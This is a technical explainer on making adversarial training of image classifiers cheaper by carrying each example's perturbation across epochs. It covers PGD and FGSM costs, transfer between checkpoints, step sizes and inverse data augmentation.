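# Reusing adversarial perturbations across epochs in adversarial training

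## What adversarial training does and why it is expensive

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to resist inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. For each training example, an attack procedure searches for a small change that causes the current model to make a mistake, and the model then trains on the changed example with the correct label. Researchers have used the method since 2013, and it has outlasted most other defences against such inputs. It is slow because the search takes up most of the computing time, and in the usual form of the method the search starts from scratch each time an example is used. A faster family of methods saves each example's change and resumes the search from it on the next pass through the data.

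### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how to make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and produced one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Other networks, including some trained on entirely different data, also misclassified a fairly large share of these images.

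The perturbation, written δ, is the change added to an image x to produce x + δ. Its size must be limited, because an unlimited change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Most work on images uses an L-infinity bound, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. With ε = 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes), each of the 3,072 values in an image can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

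Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here f is the model, θ its weights, y the correct label, and L the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximization finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget for each input. The outer minimization finds the weights that minimize the average loss over the data when every input is perturbed this way.

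In practice, training alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, an attack finds a good δ for each example in the batch. Then, with δ fixed, the weights take an ordinary training step on x + δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this second step. If δ is the inner maximum and the loss is smooth, the gradient at x + δ gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, because its loss has kinks and attacks find only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. The argument needs a strong δ but allows any method of finding it.

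### From one gradient step to many

The first attacks relied on a slow general-purpose optimiser. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. Their argument was that neural networks behave almost linearly in their inputs. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then for small δ the loss rises by roughly the sum of g_i δ_i over all pixel values. Each term is largest when δ_i has the sign of g_i and the full size ε, which gives

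$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\right)$$

The resulting rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. This sum grows with the number of pixels, so an invisible change can have a large effect even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

A variant starts from a random point in the budget. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, draw a noise image η uniformly between −ε and ε, take the gradient there, and step:

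$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\left[\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\right)\right]$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which for an L-infinity bound means clipping every value to the range from −ε to ε. The step size α is 1.25ε, or 10/255 on CIFAR-10.

Both versions trust a single gradient over a long step, and the loss of a deep network bends along the way. Projected gradient descent with k steps, PGD-k, takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

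$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\left[\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t), y)\right)\right], \qquad t = 0, \dots, k-1$$

The starting point δ₀ is zero or, more often, random. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD finds perturbations with about as high a loss as any gradient-based search will find, though it cannot rule out a rare perturbation with a higher loss.

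### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

Even PGD with many steps can overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss that PGD normally maximizes. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that it is rounded to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but that alone made PGD effective again on one published defence.

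Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (AA) combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one maximizes the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, is a different kind of gradient attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. It has since become the common standard for measuring robustness and is used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on 98 CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard at ε = 8/255 alone.

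The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is still large for some methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained over twenty fast methods under identical conditions. One of them, the single-step method SSAT, kept 51.5% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracies measured only with PGD-20, as many were around 2020, are best read as upper bounds.

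A weak attack does even more harm when used for training. Wong and colleagues coined the term catastrophic overfitting for a failure in which a model's accuracy against PGD drops to 0% within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while the model still resists the single-step attack it trains on. In their CIFAR-10 runs, FGSM training without a random start produced 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under PGD-50. Adding a random start raised PGD-50 accuracy to 44.0%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it further to 46.1%.

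The random start only partly prevents collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it fails at larger perturbation budgets. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it mostly delays collapse, from about epoch 20 with plain FGSM training to about epoch 70 with the random start. Training with just two PGD steps did not collapse in their runs. That left multi-step attacks as the safe choice, but they require more computation.

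### Counting the cost

The computation needed for adversarial training is naturally measured in gradient passes, each consisting of one forward and one backward run of the network. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch to update the weights. Each attack step adds another pass to compute the gradient with respect to the image, which takes about as much computation as the gradient with respect to the weights. FGSM training therefore takes two passes per batch, and PGD-k training takes k + 1. PGD-10 training takes 11, ten of them for the attack.

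*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that PGD-10 training of a large residual network, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10 took 2,027 minutes, or almost 34 hours. The attack took 1,813 of those minutes, or 89% of the total, which is close to the 91% predicted from the pass count.

The saving from a shorter attack is just as regular, and so is the damage. Zheng and colleagues trained the network with different values of k and tested every version under PGD-20:

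| Attack used in training | Gradient passes per batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Training time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 2 | 93.18% | 22.30% | 435 |
| PGD-3 | 4 | 89.95% | 41.38% | 785 |
| PGD-5 | 6 | 85.24% | 43.55% | 1,140 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |

Every extra step adds about 177 minutes. The first two extra steps add 19 points of robust accuracy, while the last five add three and a half points and take nearly 15 hours. These measurements were made around 2020 on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and the absolute times are more out of date than the ratios between them. For a smaller network, ResNet-18, Pan and Yao reported in 2026 that PGD training took 6,954 seconds and FGSM training took 1,996, a ratio of about three and a half.

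Zheng and colleagues report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 55 minutes, which would mean that PGD-10 training takes 37 times as long instead of 11. But the weight updates alone took 214 minutes in the adversarial run, so the two runs must have differed in something besides the attack, perhaps the number of epochs. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) gives a cleaner comparison. It lists 780 minutes for ordinary training of a similar network and 5,418 for PGD-7, which is 6.9 times as long, compared with the 8 times expected from the pass count.

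On larger datasets, the extra computation limits adversarial training to groups with enough hardware. Shafahi and colleagues noted that earlier groups had used 53 and 128 data-centre GPUs to train robust models on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs.

### Keeping the perturbation

All of this computation is for fresh attacks, which start from the clean image or a random point near it each time the example comes up. Mądry and colleagues deliberately chose a new random start at every encounter. Over 40 epochs, PGD-10 training runs 400 attack passes on each image, in 40 separate searches. The model trains on each resulting perturbation once, and the program then discards it, although the next search will attack the same image and a model that has changed only somewhat. With reuse, the program stores the perturbation, loads it in the next epoch, improves it with one or a few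 gradient steps against the current weights, and trains the model on the result. If the perturbation keeps most of its strength from one epoch to the next, a single step per epoch can achieve what would otherwise take many.

Keeping old adversarial examples is, in a sense, the original practice. Szegedy and colleagues, whose attack was slow, trained a small digit classifier on a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. They did not refine the examples already in the pool. FGSM took little enough computation that Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples against the current model at every training step, but PGD made attacks computationally demanding again.

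Reuse across epochs differs from the "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues, which also carries perturbations forward. Their method trains on the same batch m times in a row and computes the gradients for the weights and the image in one backward pass, so each repeat also strengthens the attack. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep total computation constant. The next batch then starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which were computed for different images. Reuse across epochs keeps each perturbation with its own example and applies it again an epoch later, after hundreds of weight updates, when random cropping or flipping may have shifted the image relative to the perturbation.

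## Why last epoch's perturbation still fools the current model

Reusing a perturbation in the next epoch makes sense only if it still fools the model after the weights have changed. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples often fool networks other than the ones they were made for. Two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one training run are far more alike than two separately trained networks, so some transfer between them was to be expected. Zheng and colleagues measured how well perturbations transfer between checkpoints and based their reuse method, ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples), on the results.

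### Attacking a model through its own past

In one experiment, researchers trained a network with PGD-10, saved its weights along the way and picked one checkpoint as the target. They then computed perturbations against each of the three checkpoints before it and tried them, unchanged, on the target. For comparison, they did the same with three other networks, trained the same way from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial weights and other random choices in training).

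They scored transfer in two ways. Let s be the source model, which the attack works on, t the target, and δᵢˢ the perturbation of image i computed against the source. Error-rate transfer is the number of perturbed images that the target gets wrong, divided by the number that the source gets wrong:

$$T_{\text{error}} = \frac{\#\{i : f_t(x_i+\delta_i^s) \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f_s(x_i+\delta_i^s) \neq y_i\}}$$

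Loss transfer makes the same comparison with the loss, so it also picks up a perturbation that has weakened without changing the predicted class:

$$T_{\text{loss}} = \frac{\sum_i L(f_t(x_i+\delta_i^s),\, y_i)}{\sum_i L(f_s(x_i+\delta_i^s),\, y_i)}$$

Both ratios equal 1 when the perturbations hurt the target as much as the model they came from.

The transfer ratio from every neighbouring checkpoint was above 0.93, higher than from the networks with other seeds. For example, if the source misclassifies 530 of 1,000 perturbed images, about the error rate of Zheng's PGD-10-trained network on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.93 means the target would misclassify about 493. The oldest checkpoint was three epochs behind the target, so if transfer decays by a constant factor, it loses at most about 2.4% per epoch.

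The comparison with other seeds rules out the explanation that these perturbations would fool any similar network equally well. Mądry and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples transfer less between separately trained networks when the networks are larger or trained against a stronger attack, and less between two PGD-trained networks than between two ordinary ones. Zheng's networks were PGD-trained, so they are of the kind that shares fewer weaknesses across separate training runs. Much of what a perturbation exploits in such a network is specific to that run and persists for at least a few epochs.

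Both ratios divide by the damage done to the source model, so a ratio of 0.93 doesn't mean that a stored perturbation is 93% as strong as a new attack on the target would be. The error count also overstates transfer if it includes images that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. Zheng's PGD-10 network misclassified 12.5% of clean images and about 53% of attacked ones, so even a perturbation with no effect would score about 0.24.

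### Accumulating strength over epochs

Zheng and colleagues' next experiment makes the comparison with fresh attacks. They chained an attack through m successive checkpoints, taking k steps at each. The attack starts on the oldest checkpoint, takes its k steps, and hands the resulting perturbation to the next checkpoint as the starting point there:

$$\delta^{(j)} = \mathrm{PGD}_k\left(\theta_{t-m+j};\ \text{start at } \delta^{(j-1)}\right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, m$$

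Only the last k of the m × k steps use gradients of the target model θₜ. The others use gradients of earlier versions of the model. If those steps did not help fool θₜ, the chained attack would be no stronger than a fresh PGD-k.

The chained attack was much stronger. On MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), one step per epoch over 40 epochs matched a fresh PGD-35 attack. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over 10 epochs matched PGD-12. The literature on reuse calls this growth in strength accumulation. Training with one step per epoch takes two gradient passes per batch, compared with 13 for PGD-12 and 36 for PGD-35.

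On MNIST, 40 steps spread over old models were as strong as 35 fresh ones, so each old step was on average nearly 90% as effective as a fresh step. On CIFAR-10, ten old steps matched twelve fresh ones, which is surprising because old steps are unlikely to be more effective than fresh ones. This is probably because the strength of PGD levels off as steps are added, so PGD-10 and PGD-12 are almost equally strong and a small difference in loss can shift the match by a couple of steps.

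Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) show this levelling off directly in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*. They proposed spreading an attack over successive epochs at almost the same time as Zheng and colleagues, but supported it with a different measurement. They kept the model fixed, stopped a 30-step attack early, and divided the error rate at that point by the error rate of the finished attack. Against undefended networks, the ratio levelled off after about five steps. Against adversarially trained networks, it climbed quickly to about 0.8 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, then rose slowly. The slowdown began at about the step where the attack could first reach the full perturbation budget ε, which was step 10 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (step size ε/10) and step 7 on CIFAR-10 (step size ε/7).

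Liu's measurement also shows a drawback that Zheng's equivalences don't capture. The chain reaches PGD-12 strength only at its end, but the model trains on the perturbation at every stage. With one step of ε/7 per epoch, the first six or so epochs would train on attacks well short of full strength. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on their spread-out perturbations resisted attacks less well than models trained on full iterative ones. They therefore kept the chain running for longer than it takes to reach the edge of the budget, so that most epochs use strong perturbations.

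### Why a small change in the weights usually matters little

Suppose the weights move from θ to θ + Δ while the perturbation δ stays fixed. To first order, the loss at x + δ changes by the inner product of Δ and the loss gradient with respect to the weights at that point. Late in training, one epoch moves the weights only slightly, so the loss at the old perturbation should stay close to what it was.

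A paper on a different kind of perturbation turns this intuition into a bound. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) protects language models against people who retrain them on harmful examples. There the perturbation δ is a shift in the model's weights, computed by simulating T steps of the harmful retraining. The defender then reuses this one shift for k weight updates. With σ for the relative error in the defender's gradient, the paper proves informally that for a small learning rate η

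$$\sigma(\theta_k) \le B_\eta + \eta^2 M_- M_+ T k + O(\eta^3)$$

The constants M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the attacker's and the defender's losses can change. The term B_η is of order η, the learning rate, and doesn't depend on k, the number of updates since the attack, so reuse adds to the error only at second order in η. A companion result in the same paper suggests that B_η is roughly ηM₋T, which would make the reuse term about ηM₊k times B_η. Reuse then adds relatively little error as long as ηk is small compared with 1/M₊. The same reasoning ought to apply to perturbed images, though the paper doesn't cover them, and reuse after a full epoch means k is several hundred.

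All of this assumes that the loss is smooth, which can stop being true during training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD-10 attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. This is only indirect evidence about transfer, because Pan compared two attacks on the same weights rather than one perturbation on two sets of weights. But it shows that a model's response to attacks can change greatly within a fraction of an epoch. Zheng's experiment probably did not include this case, because it used PGD-10 training, which does not normally collapse in this way.

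Old perturbations do not necessarily weaken when a model collapses. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, had already run an experiment similar to Zheng's. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger network on CIFAR-100 with FGSM, saved the weights at every epoch, and attacked the best model with FGSM perturbations from all of its earlier checkpoints. Perturbations from early checkpoints fooled it more often than those from late ones. They argue that FGSM training teaches a network to produce weak FGSM attacks against itself without becoming robust, and that perturbations from before this happened stay effective. In such a run, an old stored perturbation would be a better attack than a fresh FGSM step.

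Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, cast some doubt on that explanation. They trained two ResNet-18 networks separately on ordinary images and attacked every third epoch of one with perturbations from every third epoch of the other. The best perturbations came from epochs 20 to 40 of the source, almost regardless of how long the target had trained. An iterative attack from the best of these epochs cut a separately trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 2.2%, compared with 22.4% for the same attack from the fully trained source. So intermediate checkpoints can give stronger attacks than the fully trained model even without FGSM training. But these attacks passed between two separate runs of ordinary training, so they are only weak evidence about reuse, which carries perturbations between neighbouring epochs of a single adversarial run.

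### How far the result carries

Zheng's target had trained on fresh PGD-10 perturbations. In a run with reuse, the model has already trained on the perturbation it is about to see again, and that update lowered the loss at exactly that point. Because this is one update among hundreds, it may weaken the perturbation only slightly more, but the checkpoint experiment doesn't measure the effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), an interpretability paper, raises a related concern about its own training method, which keeps a single set of adversarial variables across batches and updates them for three steps on each. The paper says this takes less compute than starting afresh but is "not principled", because the model being trained might trap the adversary in a poor local optimum. For evaluation, it therefore uses new adversarial variables on every batch and more steps.

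The loss ratio and the PGD equivalences are also both based on averages. A loss ratio of 0.93 could mean that every perturbation weakened by 7% or, among images with equal losses, that 7% of the perturbations stopped working altogether while the rest kept their full strength. The difference matters for robustness, which depends on the worst perturbation for each image. Matching PGD-12 on average loss is also a modest standard compared with AutoAttack.

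MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small datasets of small images, but later evidence comes from a larger model trained on text. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) trained BERT, a language model, to classify IMDB film reviews, adding perturbations to the vectors that represent the words. For 1,000 test reviews, they compared the signs of the perturbations from successive epochs in each dimension. The signs agreed in 77% to 97% of dimensions, depending on the epoch, whereas unrelated perturbations would agree in about 50%. This agreement corresponds to a cosine between 0.54 and 0.94 for the sign vectors.

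These figures may overstate how well perturbations agree between epochs. Yang and colleagues start each training perturbation with the signs of the previous epoch's perturbation and random magnitudes, then add one gradient step. If they built the measured perturbations the same way, some of the agreement comes from the procedure. But they also found over 90% agreement between single-step and multi-step perturbations of the same model, which suggests that BERT's gradient changes little over the distance an attack travels. That would make stable directions between epochs less surprising. The reviews came from the test set, so BERT had not trained on their perturbations, and these results also leave open how training on a stored perturbation affects its ability to fool the model.

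High transfer may also explain less of the benefit of reuse than it seems to. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one FGSM step per batch, starting either from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch or from the previous batch's perturbations, which belonged to unrelated images. At their best checkpoints, the matched and unmatched starts reached 47.94% and 47.47% accuracy under AutoAttack. At the end of training the order reversed, with 46.83% for the matched start and 47.17% for the unmatched one. These gaps could well be noise, whereas the unmatched start should have done much worse if the match between image and perturbation were essential. Neither version collapsed, so a start that is adversarial for some image, even a different one, may be enough to keep single-step training stable.

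## How a perturbation is carried forward and refined

ATTA differs from ordinary PGD training only in where the attack starts. The gradient steps, clipping and weight update are the same.

### The algorithm

Write δᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for the perturbation of image i in epoch j. With k refinement steps of size α, Zheng and colleagues compute it from the previous one as follows:

$$\delta_i^{(j,0)} = \delta_i^{(j-1)}$$

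$$\delta_i^{(j,t+1)} = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\left[\delta_i^{(j,t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{(j,t)}),\, y_i)\right)\right], \qquad t = 0, \dots, k-1$$

$$\delta_i^{(j)} = \delta_i^{(j,k)}$$

The first line is the whole difference from PGD-k. ATTA-1, ATTA-3 and ATTA-10 are the versions with k = 1, 3 and 10. In plain notation, training runs like this:

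```
for each example i:
    store[i] = starting perturbation

for epoch = 1 to N:
    for each batch of examples i, with images x and labels y:
        δ = store[i]
        crop and flip x at random, and δ in the same way
        repeat k times:
            g = gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to the image
            δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        θ = θ − η · gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to θ
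        store[i] = δ with the crop and flip undone
```

The store holds one array per training example, with the same shape as the image, which is 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10. The array can be either the perturbation or the perturbed image, since the clean image is always available to convert between them. There is nothing to load in the first epoch, so it amounts to a fresh k-step attack.

After loading δ, the program applies the image's random crop and flip to it, so that each value stays on its own pixel. It then refines δ using new gradients, starting where the old attack ended, and each step can undo earlier ones that no longer help. The program also periodically discards the stored perturbations and starts again, which the pseudocode leaves out.

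The clipping keeps x + δ within ε of the clean image, not of the image the program loaded. A footnote in Zheng's paper makes this explicit, although one line of its pseudocode passes the attack an undefined variable where the clean image seems to be meant. If the budget were centred on the loaded image, a single step of 0.015 would always fit inside a budget of 0.031 and the clipping would never take effect. Ten epochs of steps in one direction would then move a pixel by 0.15, almost five times the budget, and the model would be training against a much larger attack than the one it is meant to resist.

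The program uses the refined perturbation for the weight update, then writes it back to the store. By the time the program uses it again, the weights have changed by about one epoch of updates. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates. If the program reshuffles the data each epoch, the gap can range from 1 update, for an image in the last batch of one epoch and the first batch of the next, to 781 updates, for an image that goes from the first batch to the last.

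Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, describe the one-step version as block coordinate ascent. They treat the perturbed copies of all n training images as one vector, which the attack changes to raise the loss while training changes the weights to lower it. Each batch updates the weights and only the block of the vector that belongs to its own images. On this view, the one-step attacks form a single long attack on the whole training set, rather than many separate weak ones. This long attack advances one step per epoch, with weight updates in between.

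### One pixel over nine epochs

In the one-step CIFAR-10 setting, pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.031 (about 8/255) and the step is 0.015. Suppose the perturbation at one pixel starts at zero, and the gradient there is positive for four epochs, then negative from the fifth epoch on.

| Epoch | Gradient sign | Stored perturbation after refinement | Fresh one-step attack from zero |
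|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | + | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| 3 | + | 0.031 (clipped from 0.045) | 0.015 |
| 4 | + | 0.031 (clipped from 0.046) | 0.015 |
| 5 | − | 0.016 | −0.015 |
| 6 | − | 0.001 | −0.015 |
| 7 | − | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| 8 | − | −0.029 | −0.015 |
| 9 | − | −0.031 (clipped from −0.044) | −0.015 |

As long as the gradient's sign stays the same, the stored perturbation reaches the bound on the third epoch and has twice the effect of the fresh attack from then on. A random start doesn't help the fresh attack here. If the attack draws its start uniformly from the budget, clipping reduces the average movement in the gradient's direction to about 0.013.

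After the sign flips, the stored perturbation is worse for three epochs. In epochs 5 and 6 it still has the wrong sign, so at this pixel it makes the image slightly easier to classify. It needs five steps to cross from one side of the budget to the other.

How often the sign can change before reuse stops paying can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose the gradient sign flips from one epoch to the next with probability f, and the budget is exactly two steps wide on each side, so ε = 2α. Let u be the perturbation measured along the current gradient, in units of α, after the refinement step. If the sign holds, the next u is u + 1, capped at 2. If it flips, the old perturbation now counts with the opposite sign, and the next u is 1 − u. So u only takes the values 2, 1, 0 and −1. In the long run these occur in the proportions 1 : f : f : f, and the average is

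$$\bar{u} = \frac{2 + f + 0 - f}{1 + 3f} = \frac{2}{1+3f}$$

A fresh step from zero always has u = 1. To first order the loss rises in proportion to u, so reuse raises it more than a fresh step does when f is below one third. Reuse raises the loss about 1.5 times as much as a fresh step at f = 0.1, and 0.8 times as much at f = 0.5, where the old sign carries no information. Yang and colleagues' perturbations for film reviews changed sign in 3% to 23% of dimensions between epochs. Those rates are below one third, but they are for the perturbations, which change sign less readily than the gradients used to compute them.

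A fresh step of the same size, ε, would reach u = 2 at once, and no perturbation could do better if the loss were linear. The argument for carrying a perturbation forward therefore depends on the curvature of the loss, which makes a single long step unreliable. A stored perturbation is usually already near the edge of the budget, so its next gradient is measured close to the point the model will train on.

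### Gradient passes per batch

ATTA-k takes k + 1 passes per batch, as PGD-k does, so it saves computation only by using a smaller k. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of attack steps a perturbation can accumulate on CIFAR-10, where Zheng and colleagues reset the perturbations every ten epochs.

| Training method | Passes per batch | Passes per image over 40 epochs | Most attack steps behind one perturbation |
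|---|---|---|---|
| ATTA-1 | 2 | 80 | 10 |
| ATTA-3 | 4 | 160 | 30 |
| ATTA-10 | 11 | 440 | 100 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 440 | 10 |

ATTA-1 uses 18% of the passes of PGD-10, and ATTA-3 uses 36%. ATTA-10 uses as many passes as PGD-10, so the only reason to run it is to get a stronger attack for the same computation. An ATTA-1 perturbation has accumulated ten steps only in the last epoch before a restart, and it averages 5.5 steps over the ten epochs.

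ATTA-1 takes two gradient passes, as many as FGSM training. It could save one by computing the image and weight gradients in the same backward pass, as "free" training does, but the model would then train on the loaded perturbation before it was refined. With the second pass, the weights are updated against an attack on the current model instead of last epoch's. Loading, transforming and saving the perturbations takes some additional time but no gradient passes.

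### Step sizes and schedules

Zheng and colleagues use a smaller step when there are more of them. These are their CIFAR-10 values, with the distance a pixel can travel in one epoch and the epoch in which it first reaches the bound if it starts from zero and its gradient sign holds:

| Refinement steps k | Step size α | Farthest travel per epoch (k × α) | Reaches 0.031 in epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
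| 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.070 | 1 |

ATTA uses a step size of 0.007 for every k above 3. This is close to the 2/255 (0.0078) that Mądry and colleagues used for PGD-7, so with many steps ATTA's step size is roughly the usual one for PGD.

With one step per epoch, the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget soon enough to be useful only if the step is long. With a step of 0.007, ATTA-1 would need five epochs to get there, half of the ten before the next restart. Even if no sign ever changed, the perturbation's average size over those ten epochs would be 0.026, against 0.029 with a step of 0.015. But long steps are less accurate, because a sign step always moves a pixel by the full step size α, however small the gradient is. If the loss peaks somewhere inside the budget, the attack jumps back and forth across the peak and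 can miss it by up to α. Shorter steps land closer to the peak, and with ten of them per epoch the attack can cross the whole budget and still have steps left for correction, so longer steps have no advantage there.

Huang and colleagues found that lengthening ATTA-1's step strengthens the attack and raises robust accuracy up to a point, after which training collapses. They used a step of 4/255 (0.0157) with a budget of 8/255. Two such steps span the budget exactly, so a pixel can reach the bound on the second epoch, whereas with a step of 0.015 it would need a third.

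Zheng and colleagues train for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, 60 on MNIST and 20 on ImageNet. On MNIST they never restart the perturbations, so by the last epoch an ATTA-1 perturbation has been through 60 attack steps. Huang and colleagues shortened the CIFAR-10 run to 30 epochs and lengthened the ImageNet run to 90. Their CIFAR-10 learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 at epoch 24 and 0.001 at epoch 28. Each drop shrinks the weight updates by about a factor of ten, so stored perturbations should become outdated much more slowly in the last six epochs than in the first 24. Most of a short run therefore happens while the weights are changing fastest, when a single refinement step has to make up for the largest changes.

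The code that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) released follows the same structure. One script generates what they call accumulative adversarial examples, and another applies and reverses the random crops and flips. Each run has its own configuration file, named after the dataset, the value of k and the training loss, which is either the ordinary adversarial loss or that of TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The example commands in the instructions for attacking a trained model load the checkpoint from the final epoch, 60, for MNIST, but from epoch 38 of 40 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 checkpoint seems to have been chosen as the best one, and if it was chosen using the test images, its score would be slightly higher than that of a checkpoint fixed in advance.

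An attack can be carried forward without the sign step. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* updates its persistent adversarial variables with Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable, and places this approach in the same broad family as methods that spread the inner maximization over many weight updates.

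## How stored perturbations go stale and how that is repaired

An attack fits a perturbation to one view of an image and one set of weights. By the next epoch both have changed, and the perturbation has gone stale, meaning it has lost some of its strength. Zheng and colleagues built three repairs for this into ATTA. They tested two by training without them, but did not do this for the third, a periodic restart of all perturbations.

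### The image shifts under the perturbation

The usual CIFAR-10 training recipe, which ATTA follows, pads each 32 × 32 image with a 4-pixel border, crops a random 32 × 32 window from the 40 × 40 result, and flips it horizontally half the time. The window has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions, so each image has 162 views, and two successive epochs use the same view 0.6% of the time. On average, the two windows are about three pixels apart along each axis.

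Suppose that in one epoch the window starts at row 2, column 7 of the padded image, counting from zero, and the program doesn't mirror the view. The pixel at row 20, column 20 of the padded image then sits at row 18, column 13 of the view, and the attack computes a value for it there. In the next epoch the window starts at row 6, column 1, and the program mirrors the view. If the program adds the old perturbation to the new view unchanged, that value lands on the pixel at row 24, column 19 of the padded image. The attack sets each value from the sign of the gradient at one pixel, so a value that lands four rows away may well have the wrong sign.

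Zheng and colleagues repair this with inverse data augmentation. The program records the window and flip it used, and after the attack it reverses them to write each value back to its pixel in the padded image. In the next epoch, it applies the new window and flip to both the clean image and the stored perturbation. In the example, the value returns to row 20, column 20, and appears at row 14, column 12 of the next view, on the same pixel as before. The store must also cover the border, because the attack perturbs any border pixels that fall inside the window. On CIFAR-10, that makes 4,800 values per image instead of 3,072.

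Zheng and colleagues tested the repair by training ATTA-1 with it, without it, and without any augmentation, using both the ordinary adversarial loss and TRADES.

| Training loss | Random crop and flip | Inverse augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | not needed | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Ordinary | yes | no | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Ordinary | yes | yes | 85.71% | 50.96% |
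| TRADES | no | not needed | 81.87% | 41.65% |
| TRADES | yes | no | 90.46% | 48.38% |
| TRADES | yes | yes | 85.04% | 54.50% |

Aligning the perturbations adds 8.4 points of robust accuracy with the ordinary loss and 6.1 with TRADES. It also lowers clean accuracy by more than five points, as one would expect if the misaligned perturbations were weak and the model was training on images closer to clean ones. Dropping the augmentation also keeps every perturbation on its own pixels, but it gives the worst robust accuracy with either loss. A model that sees the same 50,000 images in every epoch probably overfits them, which cancels the gain from avoiding misalignment.

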